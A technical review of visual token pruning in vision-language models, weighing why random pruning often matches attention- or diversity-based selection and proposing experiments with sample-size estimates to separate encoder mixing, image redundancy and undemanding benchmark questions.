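Attention-based pruning performs better in the first four rows, where the images are simple, and diversity-based pruning performs better in the rest. The POPE differences are more reliable than the MME ones, because POPE has thousands of questions and the MME subtests are small. High-norm tokens tend to form on plain backgrounds and attract [CLS] attention, so part of the low entropy in simple images may come from these sinks rather than from the object.

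Baek and colleagues tested their explanation by using each image's effective rank to set how many tokens to choose by attention. With 64 tokens kept, this raised the retention of Zhang and colleagues' method from 92.8 to 93.8 percent. Reversing the rule, so that plain images got more of the diverse tokens, lowered it to 91.8 percent. Both changes are small but in the expected direction.

The effective ranks of 49 to 109 are far below the maximum of 576, so the tokens are quite redundant, though far from copies of one another. This counts against the strong form of the mixing hypothesis but not the weak one.

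When LLaVA-1.5 describes images, the choice of which tokens to keep affects the kind of error it makes. When DivPrune kept 64 tokens chosen for diversity, 57.4 percent of the captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. When Baek and colleagues replaced three quarters of those tokens with highly attended ones, that share fell to 45.2 percent, but the share of objects in the picture that the captions mentioned also fell, from 76.4 to 70.5 percent.

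Text-based scores may still help when the question is about one thing among many. Wen and colleagues tested this on Visual Haystacks, which asks about an object in one of several images. With three images, FastV scored 58.3 percent and random pruning scored 55.6. A version of FastV that took its attention from the last visual token, which comes before the question, scored 55.8. The reported uncertainties are about 1.5 points each, so these results are weak evidence of an advantage at best.

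### Keeping the lowest-scored tokens

Reverse FastV, which keeps the tokens with the least attention, is one of the clearest tests of the strong form of the mixing hypothesis, which holds that any large enough subset of tokens would work. On that hypothesis, the 144 tokens with the least attention should work about as well as 144 random ones. They retained 70.8 percent of the accuracy, while random tokens retained 95.0 percent. With 64 tokens, the figures were 61.8 and 89.1 percent. On MMBench, Reverse FastV scored 24.0 with 64 tokens, and random pruning scored 58.1.

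It's harder to say why these tokens do so badly. FastV favours the bottom of the image, so its reverse must favour the top, where photographs often show sky or ceiling. The reverse probably also keeps many dead tokens, since those receive little attention. Its failure doesn't prove that attention ranks tokens well by content, because a subset from one side of the image can fail just by missing the object.

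This doesn't make the strong form true, since that form implies that tokens from the top would be as good as tokens from anywhere else. The weak form can still hold, because random subsets almost never cluster so heavily on one side.

Endo and colleagues found a lopsided subset that did much better. In their SigLIP-based model, deleting 75 percent of the tokens, mostly from the upper part of the image, lowered accuracy by only 4.8 percent on POPE and 7.7 percent on GQA. The first three layers of the language model might have passed information from the upper tokens to the lower ones before pruning, so they reran the model with the same tokens deleted at its input. Accuracy hardly changed, so early transfer inside the language model doesn't explain the small loss.

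They concluded that many benchmark questions require little detail from the image. But the surviving tokens had already passed through the vision encoder, so the test can't rule out that the encoder had copied useful content into them from higher in the image. This is one of the few pruning results that such mixing would help to explain. The model may instead have guessed, or relied on objects near the bottom of the photograph. The collapse of the box-drawing scores shows that any copied content lacked precise locations.

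### Why the choice stops mattering in deeper layers

The quality of a score matters less in the language model's later layers. Wu and colleagues measured the information in a visual token by how much that token alone raised the probability of the correct answer. They added this up over the tokens that each pruning method kept, using 200 MME questions and LLaVA-1.5-7B. In layers 1 to 7, most methods kept more information than random pruning. DivPrune and another diversity-based method kept the most, ahead of FastV and SparseVLM. The differences narrowed after layer 10, and by layer 14 random pruning kept more than any of the methods that score tokens.

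These early-layer results seem to conflict with FastV's poor accuracy after layer 2, but adding up single-token values can explain the difference, because the total counts the same information repeatedly when tokens are similar. If ten tokens on a baseball player each raise the probability of the right answer by 0.3, their values add up to 3, but together the tokens can't raise the probability by more than 1. A method that keeps many similar tokens can therefore have a high total and still do worse than one that keeps a varied random subset.

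The decline with depth follows from how the measure works. It deletes the other visual tokens only after the question's tokens have passed through the earlier layers with every visual token present. By then the question's tokens may already have absorbed what they need from the image, in which case a surviving visual token's value would be near zero even if the token contained information about the image.

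Other experiments support this reading. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes attention knockout, a way to trace such transfers. The method blocks attention from one group of tokens to another and measures how the probability of the answer changes. If the probability falls sharply, the blocked connection carried information the model needed.

*What's in the Image?* (2024) applies knockout to the connections that lead out of the image. When the answer's tokens could not attend to the image directly, the model still reached an F1 score of 0.4 out of 1, using only the information that the question's tokens had gathered from the image. The model failed completely when the question's tokens could not attend to the image, even though the answer's tokens still could. The question's tokens evidently collect a general description of the image that later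 processing depends on.

Transfer into the text and mixing in the encoder both make the choice of visual tokens matter less, but for opposite reasons. If the encoder mixed the information completely, any single visual token would be enough, so the value of I would be high and nearly equal for all tokens at the input. Once the information has moved into the text, no visual token is necessary, and the value of I is close to zero for all of them. In LLaVA-1.5, the values are uneven in the early layers and then near zero, which fits transfer into the text rather than complete mixing in the encoder.

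The depth at which this happens depends on the model and the task. The table shows roughly where Wu and colleagues could delete all the visual tokens with little effect on accuracy.

| Model | General questions | Reading text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Layer 15 or 16 | Layer 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | Layer 20 | Layer 27 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Layer 20 | Layer 34 |

When Qwen2.5-VL reads text, it uses the visual tokens almost to its last layer, and even a random sample of them helps that late. In a test that pruned half of the tokens on average, the model scored 82.7 on TextVQA when tokens were randomly cut to a quarter of their original number from layer 25 on, and 76.3 when all of them were deleted at layer 26.

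### Choosing tokens with the answer in hand

Wu and colleagues also used their measure as an importance score. At a given layer of LLaVA-1.5, they ranked the visual tokens by I and deleted the lowest 75 percent. The pruned model consistently did better than the unpruned one. Pruning at layer 10 improved performance by 27.8 percent on MME and 6.1 percent on TextVQA.

They attribute this to distraction. In a photograph of giraffes, the most informative tokens lay on the animals, but much of the model's attention went to the grass. Deleting the grass tokens leaves the model with better evidence. If that is right, some visual tokens are harmful for a given question, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tokens are interchangeable.

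The size of the improvement is misleading, however, because the score uses the correct answer. Suppose the visual tokens contained nothing about the image and each pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" at random. Ranking them by how far they push it towards the right answer would still improve accuracy. The top quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept tokens would push the model the right way on every question. Most MME questions are yes-or-no, which makes such accidental help easy to find. A random push is much less likely to favour the exact word that TextVQA requires, and the gain there was much smaller.

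A real pruning method can't match this score because it doesn't have the answer, so the 27.8 percent is not an estimate of what better selection could achieve. Cho and colleagues' search is a fairer guide because they tested the subsets it found on separate questions, where those subsets scored below the full model.

Wu and colleagues compared their measure with a more obvious one, the drop in probability when a single token is removed from the full set. After layer 3, ranking tokens by this drop worked no better than their measure and often worse, particularly when they deleted most of the tokens. They explain that removing one token from the full set usually changes almost nothing. An informative token therefore tends to have substitutes among the other 575, but the drop doesn't show whether these are neighbouring patches of the same object or copies that the encoder has made elsewhere.

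## Whether the test questions need the image

The model may also be able to answer a question from its wording alone, or from a rough impression of the image. Most subsets of tokens will then be enough, however much the encoder has mixed information between them.

### How easy questions hide differences

Suppose that the unpruned model answers a share b of the questions correctly from the text alone, a share c from a rough impression that any well-spread subset provides, and a share d only with the help of particular details. If a pruning method keeps the necessary details for a fraction q of that last group, its accuracy is

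A = b + c + dq.

Suppose b + c is 0.6 and d is 0.1. A method that keeps the details for 30 percent of the last group scores 63 percent, and one that keeps them for 60 percent scores 66 percent. The full model scores 70 percent, so the two methods retain 90 and 94 percent of its score. The second method keeps the details for twice as much of the last group but scores only 3 points higher.

Easy questions shrink the gap between two methods but can't reverse it. They could explain why random pruning nearly ties with a better method, but not why it beat FastV on seven of eight benchmarks.

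When Jia and colleagues kept one token per grid cell, the results depended heavily on the benchmark. Every pruned row in the table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 64 tokens kept.

| Choice within each cell | MMBench | ScienceQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 tokens | 88.7 | 87.6 | 80.8 |
| Random | 83.5 | 79.6 | 44.9 |
| Longest vector | 82.8 | 80.8 | 30.5 |
| Most attention from the question's last token | 82.7 | 80.4 | 53.8 |
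| Largest change in the first layer | 84.6 | 81.0 | 55.2 |

The four methods are within 2 points of each other on MMBench and ScienceQA, but 25 points apart on TextVQA. A researcher who ran only the first two tests would conclude that it hardly matters which tokens are pruned.

### Scores without an image

The usual way to estimate b is with a blind baseline, the model's score when it receives no image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) drew wide attention to test questions that can be answered without the image. Its examples include "What is the capital of Nebraska?" and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", which contains its own answer. For 57.2 percent of ScienceQA's questions, at least six of eight language models answered correctly from the text alone.

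In the same study, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 64.1 on ScienceQA without the image and 68.7 with it. On MMBench, the scores were 19.5 and 65.0. MMBench repeats each question with the options reordered and gives credit only if the model answers every version correctly, so guessing scores close to zero.

Newer measurements vary just as widely. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7 percent on AI2D, which asks about school science diagrams, and 51.2 percent on the college-level MMMU. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that four frontier models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average without images. That figure includes lucky guesses, and none of the paper's six benchmarks appears in the pruning comparisons above. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), adding the image raised accuracy by 1 point on a medical benchmark and by 77 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents.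 On the 960 questions of *HumanVQA* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 68.9 to 51.4 percent without the images.

On POPE and MME, models do need the image. Lan and colleagues tested seven models without images, and all scored between 50 and 57 percent on these yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50.

A blind baseline can also underestimate how many questions can be answered from the text alone. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA without an image did worse on general-knowledge questions than Vicuna, the language model it is built on. The 2024 study found the reverse on ScienceQA, where LLaVA scored 64.1 and Vicuna 58.9. LLaVA may have seen similar questions in training, or it may only have learned the expected answer format.

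### Retention above the blind score

Ordinary retention credits a pruned model with everything it could have answered blind. A stricter measure is

(pruned − blind) / (full − blind).

Wen and colleagues measured 69.5 on ScienceQA for the full LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67.8 with 144 random tokens, an ordinary retention of 98 percent. With the blind score of 64.1, the stricter measure gives

(67.8 − 64.1) / (69.5 − 64.1) = 3.7 / 5.4 = 69 percent.

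FastV scored 65.3, so its retention drops from 94 to 22 percent. The table shows the same calculation for the other benchmarks in the comparison that have a usable blind score.

| Benchmark | Blind score | Random, ordinary | Random, above blind | FastV, ordinary | FastV, above blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 19.5 | 96% | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| MME | 700 | 93% | 89% | 91% | 85% |
| POPE | 0 | 92% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
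| ScienceQA | 64.1 | 98% | 69% | 94% | 22% |

The baseline for MME and POPE is the score a blind model would get if it always answered "no". MME has 14 parts. Each part gives up to 100 points for the share of questions answered correctly and up to 100 more for the share of images with both questions answered correctly. A constant answer earns 50 points per part, or 700 in total.

The POPE scores appear to be F1 scores, because Reverse FastV scored as low as 45.2, which would be worse than guessing if they were accuracies. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model finds, so a model that never answers "yes" scores 0. If the scores were accuracies, the blind score would be 50, and random pruning would retain 82 percent of the score above that.

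Only the ScienceQA figures change much, and they are the least certain. The blind score comes from a different study, and a one-point error in it could move FastV's 22 percent to anywhere from 5 to 34 percent. For the other three benchmarks, text-only answers explain little of LLaVA-1.5's high retention.

Peng and colleagues provide a rough check from a single test set-up. One of their methods, VTW, deletes all the visual tokens at once inside the language model. At the lightest pruning ratio, it scored 63.1 on ScienceQA and 21.0 on MMBench, close to the blind scores above. On SEED-Bench-2-Plus, a multiple-choice test about charts, maps and web pages, VTW scored 36.9 and the full LLaVA-1.5-7B only 38.8. Random pruning can hardly fail on such a test, and with a third of the tokens it scored 40.6. (VTW's results aren't entirely consistent, since its MMBench score rises to 50.0 at the heaviest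 ratio.)

For GQA, VizWiz and TextVQA, Reverse FastV is a rough substitute for a blind baseline, because it keeps the tokens that receive the least attention. With 64 tokens it scored 44.6 on GQA, compared with 55.9 for random pruning and 61.9 for the full model. On VizWiz it scored 48.4, compared with 50.0 for the full model and between 49.9 and 51.9 for every other method at either size. VizWiz scores are therefore almost no help in telling which tokens matter to LLaVA-1.5, but they count for an eighth of the average.

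The standard LLaVA-1.5 evaluation on TextVQA adds to the prompt words that a separate text-recognition program has read from the image. *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025) reports 58.21 percent for LLaVA-1.5 with this help, and the full model in Wen and colleagues' comparison also scored 58.2, so their test probably included it. If so, the model could copy many answers from the prompt, whichever visual tokens remained. The fact that it kept 89 percent of its TextVQA score with 144 random tokens is therefore poor evidence that the encoder copies written words into other patches.

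### Questions that a blurred image can answer

Many questions that need the image don't need much of it. In *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2-VL-7B to compare four compression methods with shrinking the image. To match a method that removes a share C of the tokens, they divided the image's width and height by D, where 1/D² = 1 − C. Removing 75 percent of the tokens therefore corresponds to halving the width and height.

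Besides FastV and VisionZip, the tests covered PruMerge+, which merges some tokens instead of deleting them, and DART, which removes near-duplicate tokens. The "all questions" rows show average retention over eight benchmarks.

| Tokens removed | Questions | Smaller image | FastV | VisionZip | PruMerge+ | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | All | 91.0 | 83.2 | 84.9 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| | Hard | 0 | 51.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 53.6 |
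| 88.9% | All | 77.6 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 71.6 |
| | Hard | 0 | 38.9 | 43.4 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| 93.75% | All | 71.0 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 59.5 | 63.2 |
| | Hard | 0 | 30.0 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.5 |

On average, shrinking the image beat all four methods at every ratio. The clearest exception was ChartQA, whose questions are about charts. With 88.9 percent of the tokens removed, VisionZip scored 48.4 on ChartQA, while shrinking the image scored 24.8.

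Liao and colleagues isolated the hard questions by keeping only those that the model answered correctly at full resolution, then selecting the ones it got wrong with the smaller image. This selection guarantees that the smaller image scores 0 on the hard questions and falls from first place to last. With 75 percent of the tokens removed, the other methods answered about half of the hard questions correctly, compared with 85 to 87 percent of the easy ones.

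Their ranking also changes. At 75 percent removal, VisionZip is the best of the four on all questions but the worst on the hard ones. This reversal depends on MME, where FastV scored 78.9 on the hard questions and VisionZip scored 54.9. MME must have few hard questions, since shrinking the image lowered its score by only 2 percent. Without MME, FastV is the worst on the hard questions instead, and at 88.9 percent removal VisionZip leads on both sets. The wider gaps between some methods on the hard questions are more convincing. On GQA with 96 percent of the tokens removed, VisionZip led FastV by 0.3 points on all questions and by 9.0 on the hard ones, as the formula above predicts.

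The hard group tests detail imperfectly because it includes questions that the full model answered correctly by luck, and a pruned model can also guess correctly on yes-or-no questions. The study didn't test random pruning, so it doesn't show whether parity holds on hard questions.

Results from Lan and colleagues suggest that a model can do well on POPE in particular with only a rough impression of the image. When they blended the images half and half with random noise, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell only from 94 to 90 percent. They also used an image generator to replace the object each question asked about with something unrelated. In 63 percent of cases, LLaVA still answered that the original object was there, presumably because the rest of the scene made it seem likely.

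Either a copied summary of the scene or scattered patches from an unmixed image could provide such an impression, so high retention on these questions doesn't favour either explanation.

### Drawing boxes and finding objects

RefCOCO asks the model to draw a box around a described object, and a box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is more than half of their combined area. The eight tests in this family offer little help to a model that has only a rough impression. Wen and colleagues' results with 77.8 percent of the tokens removed were:

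| Method | Average accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 57.8 | 100% |
| Random | 23.2 | 40% |
| Pooling | 22.7 | 39% |
| FastV | 18.8 | 33% |
| SparseVLM | 4.8 | 8% |

On the hard questions, random pruning still does as well as FastV or slightly better, but both lose well over half of the accuracy. With roughly 800 examples in total, the 4.4-point gap between them is only about twice its standard error. Easy questions are therefore a good explanation for why pruned models keep most of their accuracy, since they no longer do when the questions are hard, but a weaker explanation for why random pruning matches FastV, since it still does.

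Part of the collapse may come from lost position information. After pruning, the software can keep the surviving tokens' original position numbers or renumber the tokens consecutively. *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 tokens kept. CDPruner selects tokens that are varied and relevant to the question.

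| Method | RefCOCO, renumbered | RefCOCO, original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| FastV | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| DivPrune | 4.2 | 38.6 |
| CDPruner | 5.4 | 44.4 |

With their original position numbers, CDPruner's tokens retained 81 percent of the full model's score of 55.0. Most of the content needed to find the object had survived pruning, but renumbering the tokens made it unusable. Keeping the original numbers hurts performance elsewhere, because it spreads the tokens out and weakens the attention they receive. DivPrune's score on the perception part of MME fell from 1,364 to 1,146.

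This also makes parity on RefCOCO harder to interpret. Renumbering the tokens pushed all three methods' scores close to zero, which nearly erased the large differences between them. The comparison didn't include random pruning, so it is unclear how random tokens would compare with DivPrune's if both kept their original numbers.

Wen and colleagues again removed 77.8 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens on Visual Haystacks, in which a model searches for an object among several images. Scores on this test also cluster near the bottom of the scale, and guessing gets about 50 percent.

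| Images | All tokens | FastV | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 76.3 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| 5 | 58.3 | 53.4 | 51.3 |
| 10 | 53.5 | 52.1 | 50.8 |

With ten images, random pruning retains 95 percent of the full model's score by the ordinary measure, but only because the full model barely beats guessing. The single-image results are more informative. Counting only the part of the score above 50 percent, random pruning retains 69 percent, FastV retains 72 percent, and SparseVLM, with a raw score of 81.3, retains 86 percent. Using the question to score tokens can therefore clearly beat random pruning on this task, although SparseVLM did far worse than random pruning at drawing boxes.

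### Reading text and documents

OCRBench is a better test of reading than LLaVA's version of TextVQA. A model can rarely guess the exact words in an image, and VTW scored only about 1 on it. These are the scores that Peng and colleagues measured:

| Model | Tokens kept | Random | FastV | DivPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (full: 30.2) | 33% | 24.8 | 27.0 | 28.4 |
| | 22% | 22.2 | 25.4 | 27.9 |
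| | 11% | 19.1 | 16.8 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (full: 78.3) | 33% | 53.3 | 50.5 | 65.4 |
| | 22% | 45.6 | 36.4 | 57.5 |
| | 11% | 31.1 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

(The random scores for Qwen2.5-VL are for pruning after layer 2, where FastV also prunes.)

DivPrune beats random pruning by 10 to 12 points on Qwen2.5-VL, but on ScienceQA the two methods are at most 1 point apart with the same model. Easy questions can therefore hide a better method's advantage, which probably explains some reports of parity. FastV, however, falls further behind random pruning on Qwen2.5-VL as the number of tokens shrinks. It does poorly because of the tokens it chooses, and harder questions only make this more visible.

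Documents are also hard for random pruning because their redundancy is uneven. *PixelPrune* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 to 71 percent of the patches in document and screenshot benchmarks were unique, pixel for pixel, within their image. Its method deletes blocks of pixels that exactly match a prediction from neighbouring blocks, and these are mostly blank paper. With about two thirds of the blocks kept, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 73.7 over seven document benchmarks. Shrinking the image to the same number of tokens gave 72.8, and deleting random blocks gave 59.8.

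Random deletion is as likely to remove a block of text as a block of margin. Even with two thirds of the blocks kept, a word that covers three of them stays intact only 30 percent of the time. Because the blocks were deleted before the encoder could mix information between them, the 14-point loss relative to PixelPrune doesn't measure how much that mixing would have helped.

Pruned models can lose much of their reading ability even when the encoder has processed the whole page. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that on DocVQA's long questions, keeping 30 percent of the tokens cut the score from 0.946 to 0.473, and keeping 70 percent lowered it to 0.849. If the encoder had copied the text into tokens across the page, removing 30 percent of them should have lowered the score very little.

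## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers designed most of the experiments described so far for other purposes, so the results usually fit more than one explanation. The table lists each explanation's predictions for seven tests that address the question directly. "Loss" is the drop in accuracy from random pruning, and a dash means there is no clear prediction.

| Explanation | Same patches dropped before or after encoding | Only background tokens kept | High-norm tokens always kept or always removed | Patch-to-[CLS] attention blocked | Different encoders compared | No separate encoder | Only questions that need the image |
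|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder mixing | After is better | Small loss | No difference | Larger loss | Larger loss with local attention | Larger loss | Retention stays high on gist |
| High-norm tokens | After is better | Small loss | Keeping them is better | Larger loss | Larger loss with registers | Larger loss | Retention stays high on gist |
| Picture redundancy | Equal | Large loss | No difference | No change | No change | No change | Retention stays high on large objects |
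| Poor scores | – | – | – | – | – | – | Better scores beat random clearly |
| Undemanding questions | Equal | Small loss | No difference | No change | No change | No change | Retention falls |
| **Status** | Partly done | Partly done | Partly done | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly done |

None of the seven tests seems to have been run in full on a vision-language model. The row for poor scores is mostly empty because poor token scores can explain why random pruning matches score-based pruning, but not why the model stays accurate after pruning.

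### The same patches, removed before or after encoding

This test would run the comparison described earlier between giving the encoder only k random patches and giving it the whole image but keeping only those patches' tokens. The tokens must have the same position numbers in both cases, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the encoder.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the tokens left after their random deletions may still have held content from the deleted patches. They reply that removing content from the image itself gave similar results, but they removed it by blacking out regions and adding noise. A proper comparison would delete the same patches, and software for this exists for several models. *SpurLens* drops chosen patches in Llama-3.2 11B Vision, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL.

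The main confound is still that an incomplete image may damage the encoder's output. Testing with both gist questions, such as what kind of room the picture shows, and detail questions, such as what number appears in one or two patches, helps separate this damage from lost mixing. If the weak form of the mixing hypothesis is right, encoding the deleted patches should help mainly with gist questions. Damage to the encoder's output should lower accuracy on both kinds.

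The figures below are hypothetical. They assume the full model scores 80 percent on gist and 60 percent on detail, and that pruning leaves 144 of 576 patches.

| If the cause is | Gist, before | Gist, after | Gist gap | Detail, before | Detail, after | Detail gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy alone | 76 | 76 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Mixing of gist | 68 | 76 | 8 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Mixing of gist and detail | 68 | 78 | 10 | 40 | 55 | 15 |
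| Encoder damage, no mixing | 70 | 76 | 6 | 34 | 40 | 6 |
| Undemanding questions | 79 | 79 | 0 | 58 | 58 | 0 |

The pattern in the second row would support the weak form. The gist gap minus the detail gap is 8 points in that row and 0 points for encoder damage. If both effects were present, the gist gap might be 14 points and the detail gap 6, and the difference would still be 8.

The subtraction is valid only if damage lowers scores equally on both kinds of question. A damaged encoder might still recognise a beach but fail to read a digit, and the subtraction would then underestimate mixing. If detail scores are already close to guessing, they have little room to fall, and the subtraction would overestimate mixing.

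A third condition would avoid this assumption. The experimenter could fill the empty positions with patches from a different photograph, encode the combined image, and keep only the original 144 tokens. Suppose the original shows a kitchen and the other a beach. The language model never receives the beach tokens, so if it answers "beach" more often than it does when those positions are left empty, the encoder must have carried beach content into the kitchen tokens. Damage alone would cause mistakes, but it wouldn't favour "beach" over other wrong answers.

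### How many questions a 2-point difference needs

Both conditions use the same questions and the same patches, so only questions that the model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other affect the difference. Let ψ be the share of such questions and d the true difference in accuracy. At the usual 5 percent significance level, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference requires about

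n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ψ / d² = 7.84 ψ / d²

questions. If 20 percent of questions change outcome, a 2-point difference requires 7.84 × 0.2 / 0.02² = 3,920 questions. With separate sets of questions for the two conditions and accuracy near 75 percent, it would take about 7,350 in each.

Comparing the gist gap with the detail gap takes more data, because both gaps have sampling error. If ψ is the same for both, detecting a 2-point difference between the gaps requires 7,840 questions of each kind, while detecting the 8-point difference in the illustrative table would require 490.

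These numbers apply only if the questions are independent, and benchmark questions often aren't. The 591 MMBench questions in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, for example, cover only 149 images, so the paper's analysis groups them by image. If each image has m questions and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four questions per image and a correlation of 0.3, it rises from 3,920 to about 7,450.

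One random seed is also not enough. Suppose, again for illustration, that the variance of 0.20 in the paired outcomes consists of 0.05 from lasting differences between questions and 0.15 from the luck of the draw. Averaging over R draws per question then gives

n = 7.84 (0.05 + 0.15/R) / d².

With five random draws of which tokens to prune, the experiment needs 1,568 questions instead of 3,920, but even with unlimited draws it would need 980. Each image also needs its own draw. If the software reuses one seed and removes the same token positions from every image, adding questions doesn't average out the effect of that particular pattern.

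A finer measure than accuracy could reduce these numbers. For yes-or-no questions, Lan and colleagues computed the margin log p(yes) − log p(no). When they masked an object, the margin fell even though the model often still answered "yes". The margin could therefore detect a loss of evidence too small to change the answer.

Finally, both conditions must use the same test set-up. With 64 random tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 48.1 on the Chinese version of MMBench in Wen and colleagues' comparison but 4.9 in Peng and colleagues' benchmark, so a "before" score from one paper can't be compared with an "after" score from another.

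### Subsets from the background

In studies that removed only an object's tokens, the model usually failed to name the object. These studies are an extreme version of the background test, but they don't show how a small subset of background tokens compares with an ordinary random subset.

To test whether background tokens carry information about the object, an experimenter could exclude the object's tokens and a two-token border, then draw k tokens from the rest. This leaves a hole in the grid, so the control subset should have a hole of the same shape over plain background. Otherwise, the effect of poor spatial coverage could be mistaken for the effect of missing information about the object.

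A second comparison would measure copying more directly. The experimenter would encode the original image and a version with the object painted out, then keep the tokens at the same background positions from each. If the model names the object more often with the tokens from the original image, the encoder must have moved content from the object into the background. If both sets of tokens give the same result, any correct answers are guesses from context.

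The questions should cover the type of scene as well as the object. Wu and colleagues found that grass tokens carry little information about a baseball player, so a large loss of accuracy on object questions is likely. The same tokens could still carry enough information to identify a sports field.

### High-norm tokens in random subsets

Researchers have removed high-norm tokens from otherwise complete sets, where hundreds of other tokens could make up for the loss. A random subset has fewer tokens that could do this. The test would compare three kinds of 64-token subset: ordinary random ones, ones that always include the image's high-norm tokens, and ones that never do. The high-norm tokens would count toward the 64, so including them wouldn't make a subset larger.

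The result would also cap how much these tokens could explain. If an image has four of them, 38 percent of ordinary random subsets include at least one. If always including them rather than never including them made a 5-point difference, they would account for at most about 0.38 × 5 = 1.9 points of random pruning's average accuracy.

A repair experiment in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* suggests that the difference would be small. It starts with a blurred, noisy or dark image that makes the model answer wrongly, then swaps in visual tokens from the clean image. It measures how many clean tokens are needed to recover half of the answers that a full swap recovers. In LLaVA-1.5, swapping in the longest tokens first took 252 tokens, while a random order took 127. If a few long tokens held a summary that the model relied on, swapping in those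 few should have been enough. However, the degraded image's long tokens may already have held a fair summary, which would leave little to repair.

### Changing how the encoder mixes

Blocking attention from patches to [CLS] would test whether image-level information reaches the patches by that route. The experimenter should compare how much accuracy random pruning removes in the blocked and normal encoders, because accuracy after pruning would also reflect any general damage from the blocking. As a control, the experimenter could block the same amount of attention to ordinary patches.

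Ma and colleagues found that capping the attention patches give to [CLS] reduces the norms of high-norm tokens, but they didn't combine the cap with random pruning. Their method also redistributes the withheld attention by dividing each patch-to-patch weight by 1 − a, where a is the share that went to [CLS]. If a patch gave [CLS] 40 percent of its attention, blocking that attention raises its attention to patches by two thirds. An unchanged pruning loss could then mean that mixing doesn't matter, or that mixing between patches replaced the blocked route. Assigning the withheld attention to the patch itself would avoid this ambiguity by leaving its attention to other patches unchanged.

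Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenCLIP with a penalty on patch-to-[CLS] attention, which lets the encoder adapt. A fair test with the fine-tuned encoder would require training new projectors for both it and the original encoder.

Comparing encoders that were trained differently avoids the damage caused by sudden blocking, but the comparison is only useful if the encoders are otherwise alike. Su's four small encoders come close. One is standard, one has registers, one uses sparse attention, and one processes [CLS] and patches partly separately. All four were trained with the same data and schedule, and their accuracy on whole images is between 69.5 and 70.1 percent, but they differ by up to 6 points at labelling regions on VOC.

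An experimenter could attach the same language model to each encoder, train all four combinations on the same data, and prune their tokens at random. If random pruning works because patches contain image-level information, the sparse-attention encoder should lose the most performance, assuming it does mix less information across patches. Adding versions with local attention and versions trained through averaging would widen the range of image-level information in both directions.

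If random pruning depends on image-level content in the patches, adding registers should increase the loss from pruning mainly in large encoders, given the difference Lappe and Giese found between small and large ones. Passing the registers to the language model as well should undo the increase, and few other explanations predict both results.

### Why comparing existing models is not enough

Published vision-language models differ in encoder, resolution, training data and language model all at once, so a difference in how well they tolerate pruning is hard to attribute to the encoder. Random pruning seems to harm InternVL3-8B more than LLaVA-1.5-7B, which might suggest that LLaVA's CLIP encoder mixes more information across patch tokens. The table shows how much performance each model retains with 11 percent of the tokens kept, on the five benchmarks that Peng and colleagues used for both.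 The InternVL3 figures are for pruning at the language model's input.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MME | 88% | 85% |
| MMBench | 83% | 84% |
| POPE | 94% | 96% |
| ScienceQA | 97% | 87% |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 97% | 75% |
| Average | 92% | 85% |

The gap comes from the last two benchmarks, where LLaVA scores only slightly better with the image than without it. On the other three, both models retain 88 percent on average. The apparent difference between the encoders mostly reflects how much the image improves each model's score.

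The layer at which tokens are pruned can also distort a comparison between models. Wu and colleagues found that random pruning catches up with other methods on MME at about layer 16 in LLaVA-1.5, but only after layer 21 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, or layer 24 for reading text. Pruning both models at layer 18 would therefore compare them at different stages of using the image. Pruning at the input avoids this problem.

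### Models without a separate encoder

If mixing in the encoder makes random pruning work, deleting tokens at the input of Gemma 4 12B Unified, which has no encoder, should reduce accuracy much more than it does in other models. If redundancy in the picture is enough on its own, the loss should be similar. The closest evidence is the repair experiment in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, which includes Gemma. The table gives the number of clean tokens needed to restore half of the repairable answers, both when the tokens are added in random order and when they are added in order of their estimated effect on the answer. The four models with encoders receive the clean tokens after the connector, which links the encoder to the language model.

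| Model | Visual tokens | Random order | Share of all tokens | Most influential first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | 126.5 | 22% | 11.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 132 (median) | 27.9 | 21% | 3.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 256 | 29.4 | 11% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70 (median) | 17.1 | 24% | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4, at the input | 280 | 105.7 | 38% | 74.0 |
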